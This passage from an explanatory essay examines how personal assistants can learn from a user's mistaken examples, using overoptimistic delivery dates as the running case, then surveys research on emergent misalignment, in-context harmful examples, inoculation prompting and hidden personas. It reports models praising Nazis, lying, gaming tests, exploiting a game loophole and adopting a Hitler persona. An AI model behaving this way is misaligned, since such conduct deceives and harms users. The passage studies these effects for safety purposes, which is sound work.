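Asking is most useful at about 29%, where copying and correcting are equally bad. If the losses are measured in minutes of the translator's time, a one-minute question is worth asking at 20% or 50%, but not at 5% or 90%.

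These figures are for a single email. If one answer settles what to do in 20 future emails, a question at 50% is worth up to 40 minutes. So the assistant should ask about delivery dates, which come up with every client, before an odd word that appeared once.

The calculation also assumes that the answer is right. Suppose that translators who really want the two-day date always say so, but those who are mistaken recognize it only with probability *q*. When the translator says "I meant it", the assistant can copy the date, with an expected loss of 5(1 − *q*), or correct it, with an expected loss of 2. (Both figures include the probability of getting that answer.) If *q* is 0.8, the expected loss from copying is 1, so asking the question reduces the expected loss by 1 instead of 2. If *q* is 0.6 or lower, the expected loss from copying is at least 2, and the question is worthless because the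 assistant would do just as well to correct the date whatever the translator says.

If the translator holds the false belief, *q* is probably well below 0.6 for the question "Did you mean two days?", because the translator did mean two days. Showing the translator the records should raise *q*, though perhaps not to 1, given how the planning fallacy works.

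## Doing better than the demonstrator

Questions and records can reveal a mistake, but questions take up the translator's time and records don't exist for everything. Some methods try to surpass the demonstrator using little more than the demonstrations. Plain copying rarely succeeds, because a copy usually performs about as well as the demonstrator does on average, or slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are random. IRL has much the same limit when it looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal. To go further, a system needs some evidence about which behaviour is better.

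### Learning from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX, which starts from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. None of them has to be good. T-REX first trains a neural network to give each moment of a demonstration a reward, so that better demonstrations get higher totals. If demonstration *j* ranks above demonstration *i*, and their totals are *R*_j and *R*_i, the loss for that pair is

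−log [exp(*R*_j) / (exp(*R*_i) + exp(*R*_j))].

This is the same kind of loss as in DPO, and it falls as *R*_j rises above *R*_i. T-REX then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximizes the learned reward.

The policy can surpass every demonstration because the reward function must capture what makes some demonstrations better than others. If better players get further in a game, the network can learn to reward progress, and the policy can then get further than any of them. A ranking also rules out a reward function that is zero everywhere, which would fit any unranked behaviour.

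Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained programs. For most games, they cut the demonstrations into 6,000 pairs of short excerpts to get more training data. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, for example, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX scored 221. But in Hero, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and T-REX scored 0. In Pong, it learned to rate long games above winning ones. When human novices gave the demonstrations, T-REX beat the best of them in three of five games.

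The ranking can contain some errors. In a simulated robot task, T-REX still worked with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. When crowd workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, they got between 63% and 88% of pairs right, depending on the game, and T-REX still surpassed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. It also worked on some robot tasks without a human ranking, by treating a learner's later attempts as better than its earlier ones.

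Suppose the translator ranks the five replies after finishing the jobs, and puts the accurate one first. T-REX could learn from this that "four days" is better than "two days", but it could also learn that longer is always better, and then a promise of ten days would score even higher. The ranking can't rule this out because the replies only promise two or four days.

### Making a ranking out of noise

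D-REX, a follow-up by Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, doesn't need anyone to rank the demonstrations. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. Run this policy at several noise levels. At noise level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise acts as usual.
3. Rank the results by noise level, with the least noisy at the top.
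4. Run T-REX on this ranking.

If something becomes rarer as the noise increases, the demonstrator was probably aiming for it, while anything equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. For a simulated running robot, a single demonstration of 1,000 steps scored 188, and D-REX reached 973. In Pong it did worse than the average demonstration. Its highest score, in the game Q\*bert, came from exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

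D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that more noise makes the copied policy worse. In their tasks, Brown and colleagues found that performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a method for demonstrators of varying skill, argues that this relationship may not hold in more complex settings.

It doesn't hold for the translator with the false belief. A copy of the translator promises two days 80% of the time. If the noise picks either date with equal probability, the copy promises two days

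0.8(1 − ε) + 0.5ε

of the time, which is 65% for ε = 0.5 and 50% for ε = 1. "Two days" becomes rarer as the noise increases, so D-REX concludes that it is the better date and learns to write it every time. But a translator who wants accurate dates gets one right only 20% of the time, whereas random choices would be right 50% of the time. Here noise improves the replies, and D-REX ranks them in the wrong order.

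If the translator had instead written "four days" in four replies out of five and slipped once, D-REX would have learned to write "four days" every time. The method exaggerates whatever the demonstrator does more often than chance, which removes slips but also exaggerates biases.

### When improvement is guaranteed

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a learned policy is sure to beat the demonstrator. Let *J*\* be the highest reward that any policy could earn, and let *J*_D be the average reward of the demonstrations, both measured by the true reward function. The learned policy earns more than *J*_D if

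*J*\* − *J*_D > *d* + 2*e*/(1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount factor and *e* is the largest error in the learned reward function. The theorem describes situations by a list of features, and *d* is the largest difference, for any one feature, between how often the learned policy and the best policy encounter it. So the demonstrator has to be bad enough to leave room for improvement, and the learned reward function has to be accurate enough for the learned policy to improve.

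In the translator example, an accurate date is worth 1 and an inaccurate one 0. The translator earns 0.2 on average, so *J*\* − *J*_D is 0.8. A single choice of date has no later rewards, so γ is 0. If an assistant learns that "four days" is worth 0.9 and "two days" 0.1, it will always write "four days". Then *d* is 0 and *e* is 0.1, so the right-hand side is 0.2 and the condition holds. If it learns the reverse of the true values, *d* and *e* are both 1, so the right-hand side is 3 and the condition fails. But nobody can calculate *e* without knowing the true reward function.

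Shaikh and colleagues adapted this theorem for DITTO, which ranks the user's texts above the model's. Their version, Lemma 3.1, uses the objective from DPO, which is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

*J*(π) = E_π[*r*] − α KL(π, π_ref).

KL is the KL divergence between two policies, and π\* is now the policy that maximizes *J*. The lemma guarantees that the trained model π̂ earns more than the demonstrations do on average if

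*J*(π\*) − E_D[*r*] > α KL(π̂, π\*) − α KL(π̂, π_ref),

where E_D[*r*] is the demonstrations' average reward. It looks like a test that one could run after training. But Shaikh and colleagues also prove that *J*(π̂) = *J*(π\*) − α KL(π̂, π\*). Moving the two divergences to the left-hand side therefore turns the condition into

*J*(π̂) + α KL(π̂, π_ref) > E_D[*r*].

By the definition of *J*, the left-hand side is E_π̂[*r*], the trained model's expected reward. The lemma therefore assumes its own conclusion, that the model gets a higher reward than the demonstrations. The lemma is true, but it gives no independent reason to expect an improvement.

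The condition also can't be checked without the true reward function *r*, because *J*(π\*), E_D[*r*] and π\* all depend on it. In one of the toy cases for DITTO, the trained model promised two days 99.3% of the time, and the translator did so 80% of the time. With the same examples and trained model, whether the condition holds depends on what the translator wants. If the translator wants to win jobs, the model's average reward per reply is 0.993 and the translator's is 0.8, so the condition holds. If the translator wants accurate dates, the averages are 0.007 and 0.2, so it fails.

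The lemma is also hard to reconcile with DITTO's assumption that no policy earns a higher expected reward than the user's. If that were exactly true, a model could do better than a few of the user's texts only if those texts happened to be worse than usual.

### Estimating who is reliable

A system with several demonstrators can compare them with each other. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that learns a policy and each demonstrator's skill at the same time. Skill can vary between situations, so one person's demonstrations may get a lot of weight in one part of a task and very little in another. The method did better than ordinary imitation, without anyone having to identify the experts. One limitation the researchers acknowledge is that the method treats poor performance only as noise in a person's actions.

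A successor, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024), infers a reward function instead. It allows demonstrators to differ in how randomly they act and in how far their aims are from the true one. In a comparison that varied how far the aims were from the true one, its policies were on average 30.3% better than those from standard IRL.

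Without an external standard of skill, the system has to judge people largely by how well they agree with each other. Suppose nine translators promise two days 80% of the time, a tenth promises four days 80% of the time, and each job actually takes four days. A system that can model each demonstrator as anything from random to perfect will fit this data best by treating "two days" as correct and the tenth translator as random. A group like this is plausible because the planning fallacy is common.

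### What a worse demonstrator adds

Watching someone known to be worse than a perfect demonstrator can still narrow down the reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines one perfect demonstrator with others whose behaviour falls short by at most a known amount. For example, if a perfect translator always writes "four days" and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then "four days" is worth at least as much as "two days", but the gap could be anything up to 1. If a colleague always writes "two days" and is known to lose at most 0.2 by doing so, the gap can be at most 0.2, which leaves 36% of the combinations of rewards that fitted before.

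The colleague helps only by doing something the perfect translator doesn't do. If both wrote "four days", neither the colleague's emails nor a limit of 1 instead of 0.2 would add anything. Demonstrators who are nearly perfect but work differently are therefore the most useful. But when the only examples are five emails from one fallible person, there is no perfect demonstrator.

### Intersecting the rewards that fit

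Kim and colleagues drop the requirement for a perfect demonstrator. With *L*_k as the declared limit on how far demonstrator *k* falls short, their method keeps every reward function *r* for which

(highest possible reward under *r*) − (reward that *k* earns under *r*) ≤ *L*_k

for all demonstrators. Each demonstrator rules out some reward functions, and the method takes the intersection of what is left.

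Two people who both make mistakes can identify the right answer together. In a small example, Ana and Ben share an assistant, and both want accurate dates and friendly greetings in their emails. Ana always gets the greeting right and the date wrong, and Ben does the opposite. Let *g* be how much better an accurate date is than an inaccurate one, and *h* how much better a friendly greeting is than a stiff one. Either could be negative, but their absolute values add up to 1. In truth both are 0.5, so Ana and Ben each lose 0.5 per email, and this is their declared limit.

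If *g* were positive and *h* negative, Ana would be wrong about everything and lose 1, which is over her limit. If *g* were negative and *h* positive, the same would be true of Ben. If both are positive, *g* can be at most 0.5 under Ana's limit and *h* at most 0.5 under Ben's, so both must be exactly 0.5. The only other values that fit are −0.5 for both, the exact opposite of the truth.

Kim and colleagues choose among the remaining reward functions by comparing the demonstrators with a baseline policy, which they assume is much worse. They pick the reward function under which the demonstrators outperform the baseline by the most. If the baseline writes inaccurate dates and stiff greetings, this selects the true reward function, and an assistant that follows it gets both the dates and the greetings right. A noisy-rational model fitted to all the emails together would learn no preference,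 because each kind of date and each kind of greeting appears in half of them.

Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that it is certain to shrink if the new person does enough that nobody did before and has a small enough limit. For example, if the earlier demonstrators covered ten combinations of situation and action, and the new one spends 20% of the time on others, a limit below 0.2/10 = 0.02 is enough. (The limits are this small because the theory makes the rewards for all combinations add up to one.)

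They also prove two results on how close the remaining reward functions come to making the best behaviour optimal. One applies when some mixture of the demonstrators already behaves almost perfectly. The other doesn't need such a mixture, but at least one demonstrator's limit must exclude each seriously wrong reward function, so the limits have to be fairly tight, as they were for Ana and Ben. With limits of 0.6, the method would also have accepted any *g* between 0.4 and 0.6, while with limits of 0.4, no reward function would have fitted.

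Maximum-entropy IRL can fail in a simple case where intersection works. Suppose one reliable translator nearly always writes "four days" and many careless ones always write "two days". The careless group can lead the model to favor "two days", even if the model accounts for their being noisier. Kim and colleagues' method gives each careless translator a loose limit, which excludes nothing however many such translators there are. They give a similar example against T-REX, in which two comparisons that rank a mediocre option above the worst outweigh one that ranks the best above the worst. This example is less convincing because it omits direct comparisons between the best and mediocre options, which would correct the error.

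### Demonstrators who know different things

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one shortcut and otherwise took the best ordinary route. They measured the mismatch by how much reward the truly best behaviour would lose under the inferred reward function, so zero is perfect. The table also includes a version in which each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, until the twentieth knew them all.

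| Demonstrators | Method | Mismatch with 1 | Mismatch with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows a different shortcut | Intersection | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different shortcut | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Intersection | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

When each demonstrator knew a different shortcut, none of them was close to optimal, and most of the data showed people walking past any given shortcut. The maximum-entropy model treated this as evidence against using that shortcut, while the intersection method could combine what the demonstrators knew. The maximum-entropy model used the same fixed noise level for everyone, so a better-tuned version might have done somewhat better.

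The other test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers checked how often the trained model gave a fully correct answer a higher score than one with a single wrong tool. It did so 70.2% of the time on average, and the rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy model averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

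This test makes mistakes easier to spot than they would be with a real user, whose mistakes aren't labeled. The baseline wrote "unknown" for every tool, exactly as the demonstrators did when they didn't know the answer, so comparing the two largely cancelled out the mistakes.

The choice of baseline matters for the translator too. Kim and colleagues suggest using the original language model, because they assume people improve on it where they are competent. That seems reasonable for the translator's greetings. But if the original model writes "four days" 90% of the time, the translator differs from it most in using the short date, so this rule would favour reward functions that value short dates. DITTO's comparisons with the model's own drafts have the same problem.

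### One user as several demonstrators

A single user's examples can differ in ways these methods could use. The translator may have written some replies carefully and others on a phone between meetings. If the translator marks the hurried ones, an assistant could give them a loose limit, so that they rule out little. But Kim and colleagues had 100 runs from each demonstrator in the grid, and a single email is very weak evidence of how often someone does something.

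When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the system performs. For a personal assistant, the obvious check is whether the user approves of the drafts. This works for typos, but not for a wrong date that the user believes is right.

Examples from different tasks may be more useful, since a person can be biased in one task and not in another. Buehler, Griffin and Ross found that people underestimate how long their own work will take, but not other people's. If the translator also gives clients dates for a colleague's jobs, those emails may promise four days for the same amount of work. They could then supply the dates in place of Ben, while the translator's own replies supply the greetings. Someone still has to tell the assistant that the dates for the colleague's jobs are more reliable, and that the translator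 wants the same thing in both tasks.

A user's editing history provides rankings without extra work, because people presumably think the final version of an email is better than their first draft. T-REX could learn from these rankings that the translator prefers warmer greetings or fewer apologies. But five emails with one draft each give only five comparisons, and if a draft and its final version both promise two days, comparing them gives no information about the date.

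Some flaws come from a person's circumstances rather than a lack of skill. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies skilled people who have to demonstrate a task through restrictive controls. Its method learns to measure progress towards the goal and leaves the system free to reach it more efficiently. Similarly, a translator who types on a phone may send two-line replies but prefer fuller ones. The paper contrasts its method with T-REX and D-REX, which it says assume that the data already contains nearly optimal behaviour. That seems unfair to T-REX, given its Breakout score.

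The user could also explain what is wrong with an example. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) trains policies on written comments that describe the progress so far, point out poor actions and suggest corrections. This worked better than strong existing methods, including ones for imitation learning, in navigation, object handling and games. A comment such as "good tone, but the date was too early" shows which part of the reply to keep, unlike a rank or a confidence score. But the translator must notice the mistake before writing the comment.

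### A bias in every example

All of these methods learn from differences between better and worse demonstrations, between people, or between a demonstrator and random behaviour. If the translator wrongly believes every job takes two days and says so in all five replies, the examples contain no difference that reveals the mistake. They look the same as replies from a translator who wants to win jobs and makes no mistakes.

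The extra information that each method needs could break the tie, but the translator won't supply it. Before finishing the jobs, the translator would rank a two-day promise above a four-day one. If asked to limit how far the replies fall short of ideal, the translator would probably say that they were close to ideal. A limit that tight would wrongly rule out a strong preference for accurate dates, and a loose one would rule out nothing. More emails from the translator, or from colleagues with the same false belief, wouldn't break the tie either.

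An outside record can be used to rank the replies if they promise different dates, but someone has to decide what the record should measure. Of the original five replies, the four-day promise would rank first if the record measured whether the work arrived on time, but it might rank last if the record measured whether the client accepted.

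## How harmful or odd examples change behaviour elsewhere

The mistakes described so far occur in the same task as the flawed examples, as when a model that learns from wrong delivery dates writes wrong delivery dates. But examples can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer programming requests with insecure code and no warning. When they asked it about other things, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this spread of bad behaviour from narrow training examples to unrelated questions emergent misalignment.

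*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code after rewriting the requests so that the user wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Writing the code then no longer implied bad intentions, and those models answered ordinary questions normally.

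So the side effects seem to depend on why someone would have produced the examples. In the translator's case, this suggests that false dates could do more damage elsewhere if they look like tricks than if they look like honest mistakes. None of these experiments tested that, and they used thousands of training examples rather than five.

### Eight harmful answers in a prompt

Afonin and colleagues found that emergent misalignment can occur without any training, when the bad examples appear only in the prompt. They explained it as a conflict between staying safe and following the context. Telling the model to put the context first made the effect stronger.

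In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined which kinds of context have this effect. Their experiments are the closest to a personal assistant's situation because each prompt contained only eight examples, all reckless answers to questions about either money or extreme sports. In one version, the prompt showed the answers as demonstrations, each below its question, and ended with a new question for the model. In the other, the same answers appeared as excerpts from documents that the model could consult.

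They repeated this with ten sets of eight answers on each topic, asking 64 new questions each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time when the prompt presented the money examples as demonstrations, and 0.6% of the time when it presented the same text as documents. For sports, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. Every set of examples produced a gap, ranging from 11 to 44 percentage points. The gap was nearly as large on the 35 questions that didn't touch on money, physical danger, health or crime. People who rated a sample of the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them found a similar gap.

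Liu and colleagues then presented one set of answers about money in several other ways.

| How the prompt presented the eight answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of the assistant's earlier replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue the pattern | 52.3% |
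| Documents | 0% |
| The same documents, with a request to continue the pattern | 68.0% |

When the documents contained sensible advice, the request to continue had no harmful effect. The harmful effect required both bad examples and some sign that the model should continue in the same way.

This complicates personalization because "write the next email the way I wrote these" is a request to continue a pattern. If an assistant ignores that request, it won't sound like the user. It could narrow the request by asking the model to match the greeting and tone but take the date from the job records. That seems sensible, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a narrower request prevents the side effects.

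Examples don't have to be dangerous to change behaviour elsewhere. With eight answers that stated common false beliefs, the gap between demonstrations and documents was still about 16 points, though this test used only one set of answers. Such answers are closer to the case of a translator who is honestly wrong about how long work takes. Very few examples can be enough. Two demonstrations about money had as much effect as eight (about 40%), while 64 produced only 7.8%, partly because Gemini refused more often when the prompt was long. This test also used a single set, so the choice of examples may have mattered as well as their number.

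Most models did better than Gemini. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after the demonstrations about money, and Kimi K2.5 showed only a weak effect, mainly with false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. But Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers per condition from each of these three models, and a model that misbehaved 5% of the time would still give 32 good answers in a row about one time in five. Smaller open models showed no consistent gap, even with up to 128 examples.

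An assistant may also search the user's files for old emails instead of being given chosen examples. Liu and colleagues built a searchable collection in which half the documents contained harmful advice, then asked questions on the same topics as the documents. When the prompt presented the search results as evidence, 1.0% of answers about money and 2.6% of answers about sports were unsafe. When it presented the same results as a pattern to follow, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. For unrelated questions after financial documents, the effect was not statistically significant.

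In a further test, the user's message included a direct request to continue the harmful pattern, or a fake claim of authority for it. Gemini gave misaligned answers 40 to 56% of the time. The researchers then added a system message, which has higher priority than the user's, telling Gemini to treat the examples as untrusted evidence, and none of 420 answers was misaligned. This would be a good way to handle emails from strangers, but it is less suitable for a user's own examples, since the assistant is supposed to follow those in some respects.

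### Unusual but harmless tastes

A user's examples can be odd without being false or harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on short conversations in which the assistant stated unpopular tastes in art, music and similar matters, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. The trained model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes didn't have this effect. Two other models showed the same pattern more weakly.

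Their explanation is that the model treats the odd answers as a sign of bad intentions, so training moves it away from its usual helpful character. There is nothing malicious about liking recorder solos, but people who write fiction or jokes may often give strange tastes to unpleasant characters, and a language model could have learned that association. (This last step is a guess.)

Harmless details can also combine to give a model a harmful persona. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers to personal questions, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 answers matched Hitler's biography and used an unusual format. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the same data and asked for a name in that format, the models answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. They also gave misaligned answers to 11% of other questions in that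 format.

A real user's examples also describe one person. If the translator likes brutalist architecture, dislikes small talk and writes very short emails, a model trained on those emails might add traits it associates with such people, even if this translator doesn't have them. The assistant could end up ruder or less honest than the translator. A developer might respond by filtering unusual tastes out of the training data, but that would also be unfair, because the people who differ most from the average would get the least personalization.

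The effect may well be weaker in practice. Tan and colleagues' assistant claimed the odd tastes as its own, whereas an email assistant writes on behalf of someone else. A language model also generated their training data, and some statements were deliberately made controversial. The data contained one unpopular taste after another, but most people with a strange taste in music have ordinary opinions about many other things. Still, the result means that examples can pass a check for harmful content and have harmful side effects.

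### Requesting the unwanted trait during training

Tan and colleagues prevented most of this effect without removing the unusual tastes. They added a system prompt describing the assistant as malicious to every training example, then left it out when they tested the model. The trained model gave far fewer misaligned answers, but it still stated unpopular tastes much more often than the original model did. In this method, called inoculation prompting, developers use a prompt to request the unwanted trait during training, and the model then shows less of that trait without the prompt.

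Asking for a trait in the training prompt can keep a model from showing that trait later. Tan and colleagues tested this with two harmless traits by rewriting the answers to mathematics questions in Spanish, all in capital letters. A model trained on these answers used Spanish and capitals even in conversations about other subjects. If the training prompt said that the assistant always speaks Spanish, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. If the prompt asked for capitals instead, the model later wrote Spanish with normal capitalization. No training answer was in capitalized English or in Spanish with normal capitalization.

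The method worked less consistently in a repeat with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, trained on 2,000 examples. Asking for capitals during training worked almost perfectly. Asking for Spanish during training led to capitalized English in 75% of answers when the test prompt told the model to be concise, but only 35% when it didn't.

The proposed mechanism is that training changes a model less when the model already gives the text a high probability. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pushes up the score of the correct next token by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's current probability. In the earlier example, the model gave "two" a probability of 0.1, so the push is proportional to 0.9. If a line in the training prompt says that this writer always promises half the time a job takes, the probability might already be 0.9, and the push would then be proportional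 to only 0.1. That line doesn't make the greeting "Hiya" more likely, so training still pushes up the greeting's score by the full amount.

To test this idea, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Using the prompt "You are Bob" during training then kept the model from speaking Spanish in general. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well.

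Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, independently developed the same method. Prompts that were better at producing an unwanted behaviour before training were usually also better at preventing it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. In a fifth test, none of the prompts produced the behaviour beforehand, but some still prevented it afterwards, so a prompt's ability to produce the behaviour may only partly explain why the method works. Other researchers attribute some of the effect to the model tying what it learns to the fixed prompt used in training, regardless of the prompt's instructions.

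In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on data resembling the ratings a person with a systematic bias might give. The task was to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, and in the training data every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, while every other review had a lower one. The model learned to rely on ambiance and did badly on test data where the pattern was reversed. Adding a training prompt that said reviews about ambiance have higher ratings recovered much of the lost accuracy, and the best wording recovered most of it. Specific descriptions of the bias worked better than vague ones, and prompts about an irrelevant feature, such as food, did much worse.

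The effect of wording can be hard to predict. In a test of whether a model agreed too readily with users, a training prompt beginning "Behave as if" worked much better than an otherwise identical one beginning "Respond as if".

### How the unwanted trait comes back

Inoculation may only tie the trait to the training prompt rather than remove it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 90 personal answers, adding a training prompt about playing an unexpected character. In nine of ten training runs, the resulting model rarely or never called itself Hitler when it had no system prompt. But when they put the training prompt back, it did so nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% without inoculation.

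Other prompts could also bring the persona back, even some that shared only a few words with the training prompt or told the model to do the opposite. The results varied a lot between training runs, and with a different training prompt, only very similar wording revived the persona. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It found that a prompt revives the behaviour more strongly when the model's internal representation of it is closer to that of the training prompt, and that this closeness predicts the effect better than similarity between the prompts' text. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), negating the training prompt also often failed to prevent the misbehaviour.

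Models gave fewer misaligned answers when they were trained on their own writing. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 was given the exact training prompt and gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training examples itself, and 21.6% if another model had. Personalization is the less favourable case because it trains the model on text that a person wrote.

Two methods from 2026 replace the English prompt with something that users can't type. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a LoRA adapter to produce only the unwanted trait. They attach it while training a second adapter on the real examples, then discard the first. The first adapter can be trained on text quite different from the real examples. This also works for traits that a prompt can't produce, for example because the model refuses. In nine tests, the wanted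 traits included speaking French, using technical terms and adding academic references, and the unwanted ones included flattery and hate speech. The new methods gave better trade-offs on average than inoculation prompting, but the results were too uncertain to say how much better. Variants that suppressed more of the unwanted trait generally also lost more of the wanted one.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, instead teach the model a new token that stands for the unwanted trait, use it as the training prompt, and delete it before release. In their main tests, prompting the model with the English description of the trait produced misaligned answers 12 to 32% of the time after a version of ordinary inoculation, and at most 8% of the time after their method. The method failed for excessive agreement with users and for harassment. They conclude that it hides the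 behaviour rather than removing it. On two of three models, an attacker with access to the weights could recover part of the behaviour.

Inoculation is in commercial use despite these limits. Africa and Holmes note that Anthropic used it in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training.

### Separating a user's style from a user's errors

Suppose a developer trains a model on the translator's five replies, with a line in the prompt saying that this writer promises jobs in half the time they take, and then removes the line after training. If this works as well as it did for Spanish and capitals, the model will keep the translator's greeting but stop promising dates that are too early. It will go back to the dates it would have given without training, so the assistant will still need records of past jobs to get them right.

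Whoever writes that line must also know the unwanted behaviour before training, which Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. The line is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and inoculation provides no way to check it. If the translator quotes short dates to win jobs, the same line will suppress a real preference.

Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation did little harm when the training data didn't contain the unwanted behaviour, though it made one model worse at following instructions. This suggests that a developer can warn against typos the user hasn't made without doing much harm. But if the developer mistakes a preference for an error, the behaviour is in the data and the method will remove it as intended.

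Common errors are easier to name in advance. A company could train one adapter on many people's overoptimistic dates, attach it whenever it trains on a new user's emails, and remove it afterwards. The user wouldn't have to notice the mistake or provide extra examples. But the company would be assuming that everyone who quotes short dates has the same false belief, so the assistant should first look for evidence that this user does.

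Keeping notes about users adds a further risk. A note such as "tends to underestimate how long work takes" would be a sensible warning before the assistant drafts an email, but after inoculation it might resemble the training prompt closely enough to make the assistant propose short dates again. A developer could test for this by comparing drafts written with and without the note.

### When other people's examples strengthen the effect

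Another precaution is to dilute bad examples with good ones, which can make misaligned answers rarer but also harder to find. When Dubiński and colleagues made insecure code only 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a code format. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations worked better, but the rate with the code format was still 0.41%.

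Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can create a problem that the bad examples alone wouldn't have caused. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request included the name Michael, and each answer was a real but archaic American bird name. Afterwards, at most 10% of the model's answers to Michael on other subjects sounded like they came from the 19th century. When they added 20,000 requests from people with other names, answered with bird names still in use, the share for Michael rose to 71.9% but stayed low for everyone else.

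When all the training examples came from Michael, the archaic style could belong either to Michael or to questions about birds, and training mostly linked it to the questions. Adding ordinary examples, in which other people asked the same kind of question and got modern answers, left Michael as the only explanation for the style. Adding general instruction data instead of these bird examples had no effect.

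The same thing happened with examples of a model gaming the tests for its tasks. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on these examples with an inoculation prompt. When all 970 training examples were of this kind, they had little effect, with 6.7% of answers misaligned under that prompt, against 4.3% for the untrained model. When four fifths of the set were clean answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal prompt didn't rise, so a routine check would have missed the increase.

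A company that trains one shared model on many users' emails, with each user's name attached, would create this kind of contrast. Much of it would be useful. If other people write "Dear" and the translator writes "Hiya", the model should link "Hiya" to the translator. But it would also link the translator to the two-day promises and to anything else it associates with those promises. Other users' data can average out slips, but here it would make a consistent oddity more noticeable.

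Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula. The share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the user's name is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *qn*_c)),

where *n*_p is the number of odd examples, *n*_c is the number of clean ones, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 depending on how similar the two kinds are. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 odd examples alone give *L* = 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises this to 76%. With only five odd examples, *L* stays near 0.3% however much clean data there is.

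That suggests one user's five emails are too few to have this effect in a large shared training set. Clarke and colleagues' experiments also suggest a minimum number of odd examples. When the unwanted trait was answering Michael in German, the model needed about 500, even with 100,000 clean examples. But the formula is only a rough hypothesis, and it doesn't describe methods like DITTO, which train a separate adapter for each user.

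None of the training experiments used as few as five examples. The smallest set of odd examples that had a clear effect was the 90 personal answers, and Africa and Holmes trained on 5,000 examples per task. Only Liu and colleagues' prompts contained a handful. For an assistant with five emails, the best-supported concern is therefore the emails' effect while they are in the prompt, which is much greater for some models than others. The training results matter more for a company that collects a user's emails for years. It couldn't rule out side effects by testing each user's data separately, since the archaic bird names looked nearly harmless until the modern ones were added.

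## Which preferences a personal assistant should follow

Suppose the assistant has correctly inferred that the translator wants clients to rely on a date the translator knows is false. Better inference can't settle whether the assistant should help, because the assistant already knows what the translator wants.

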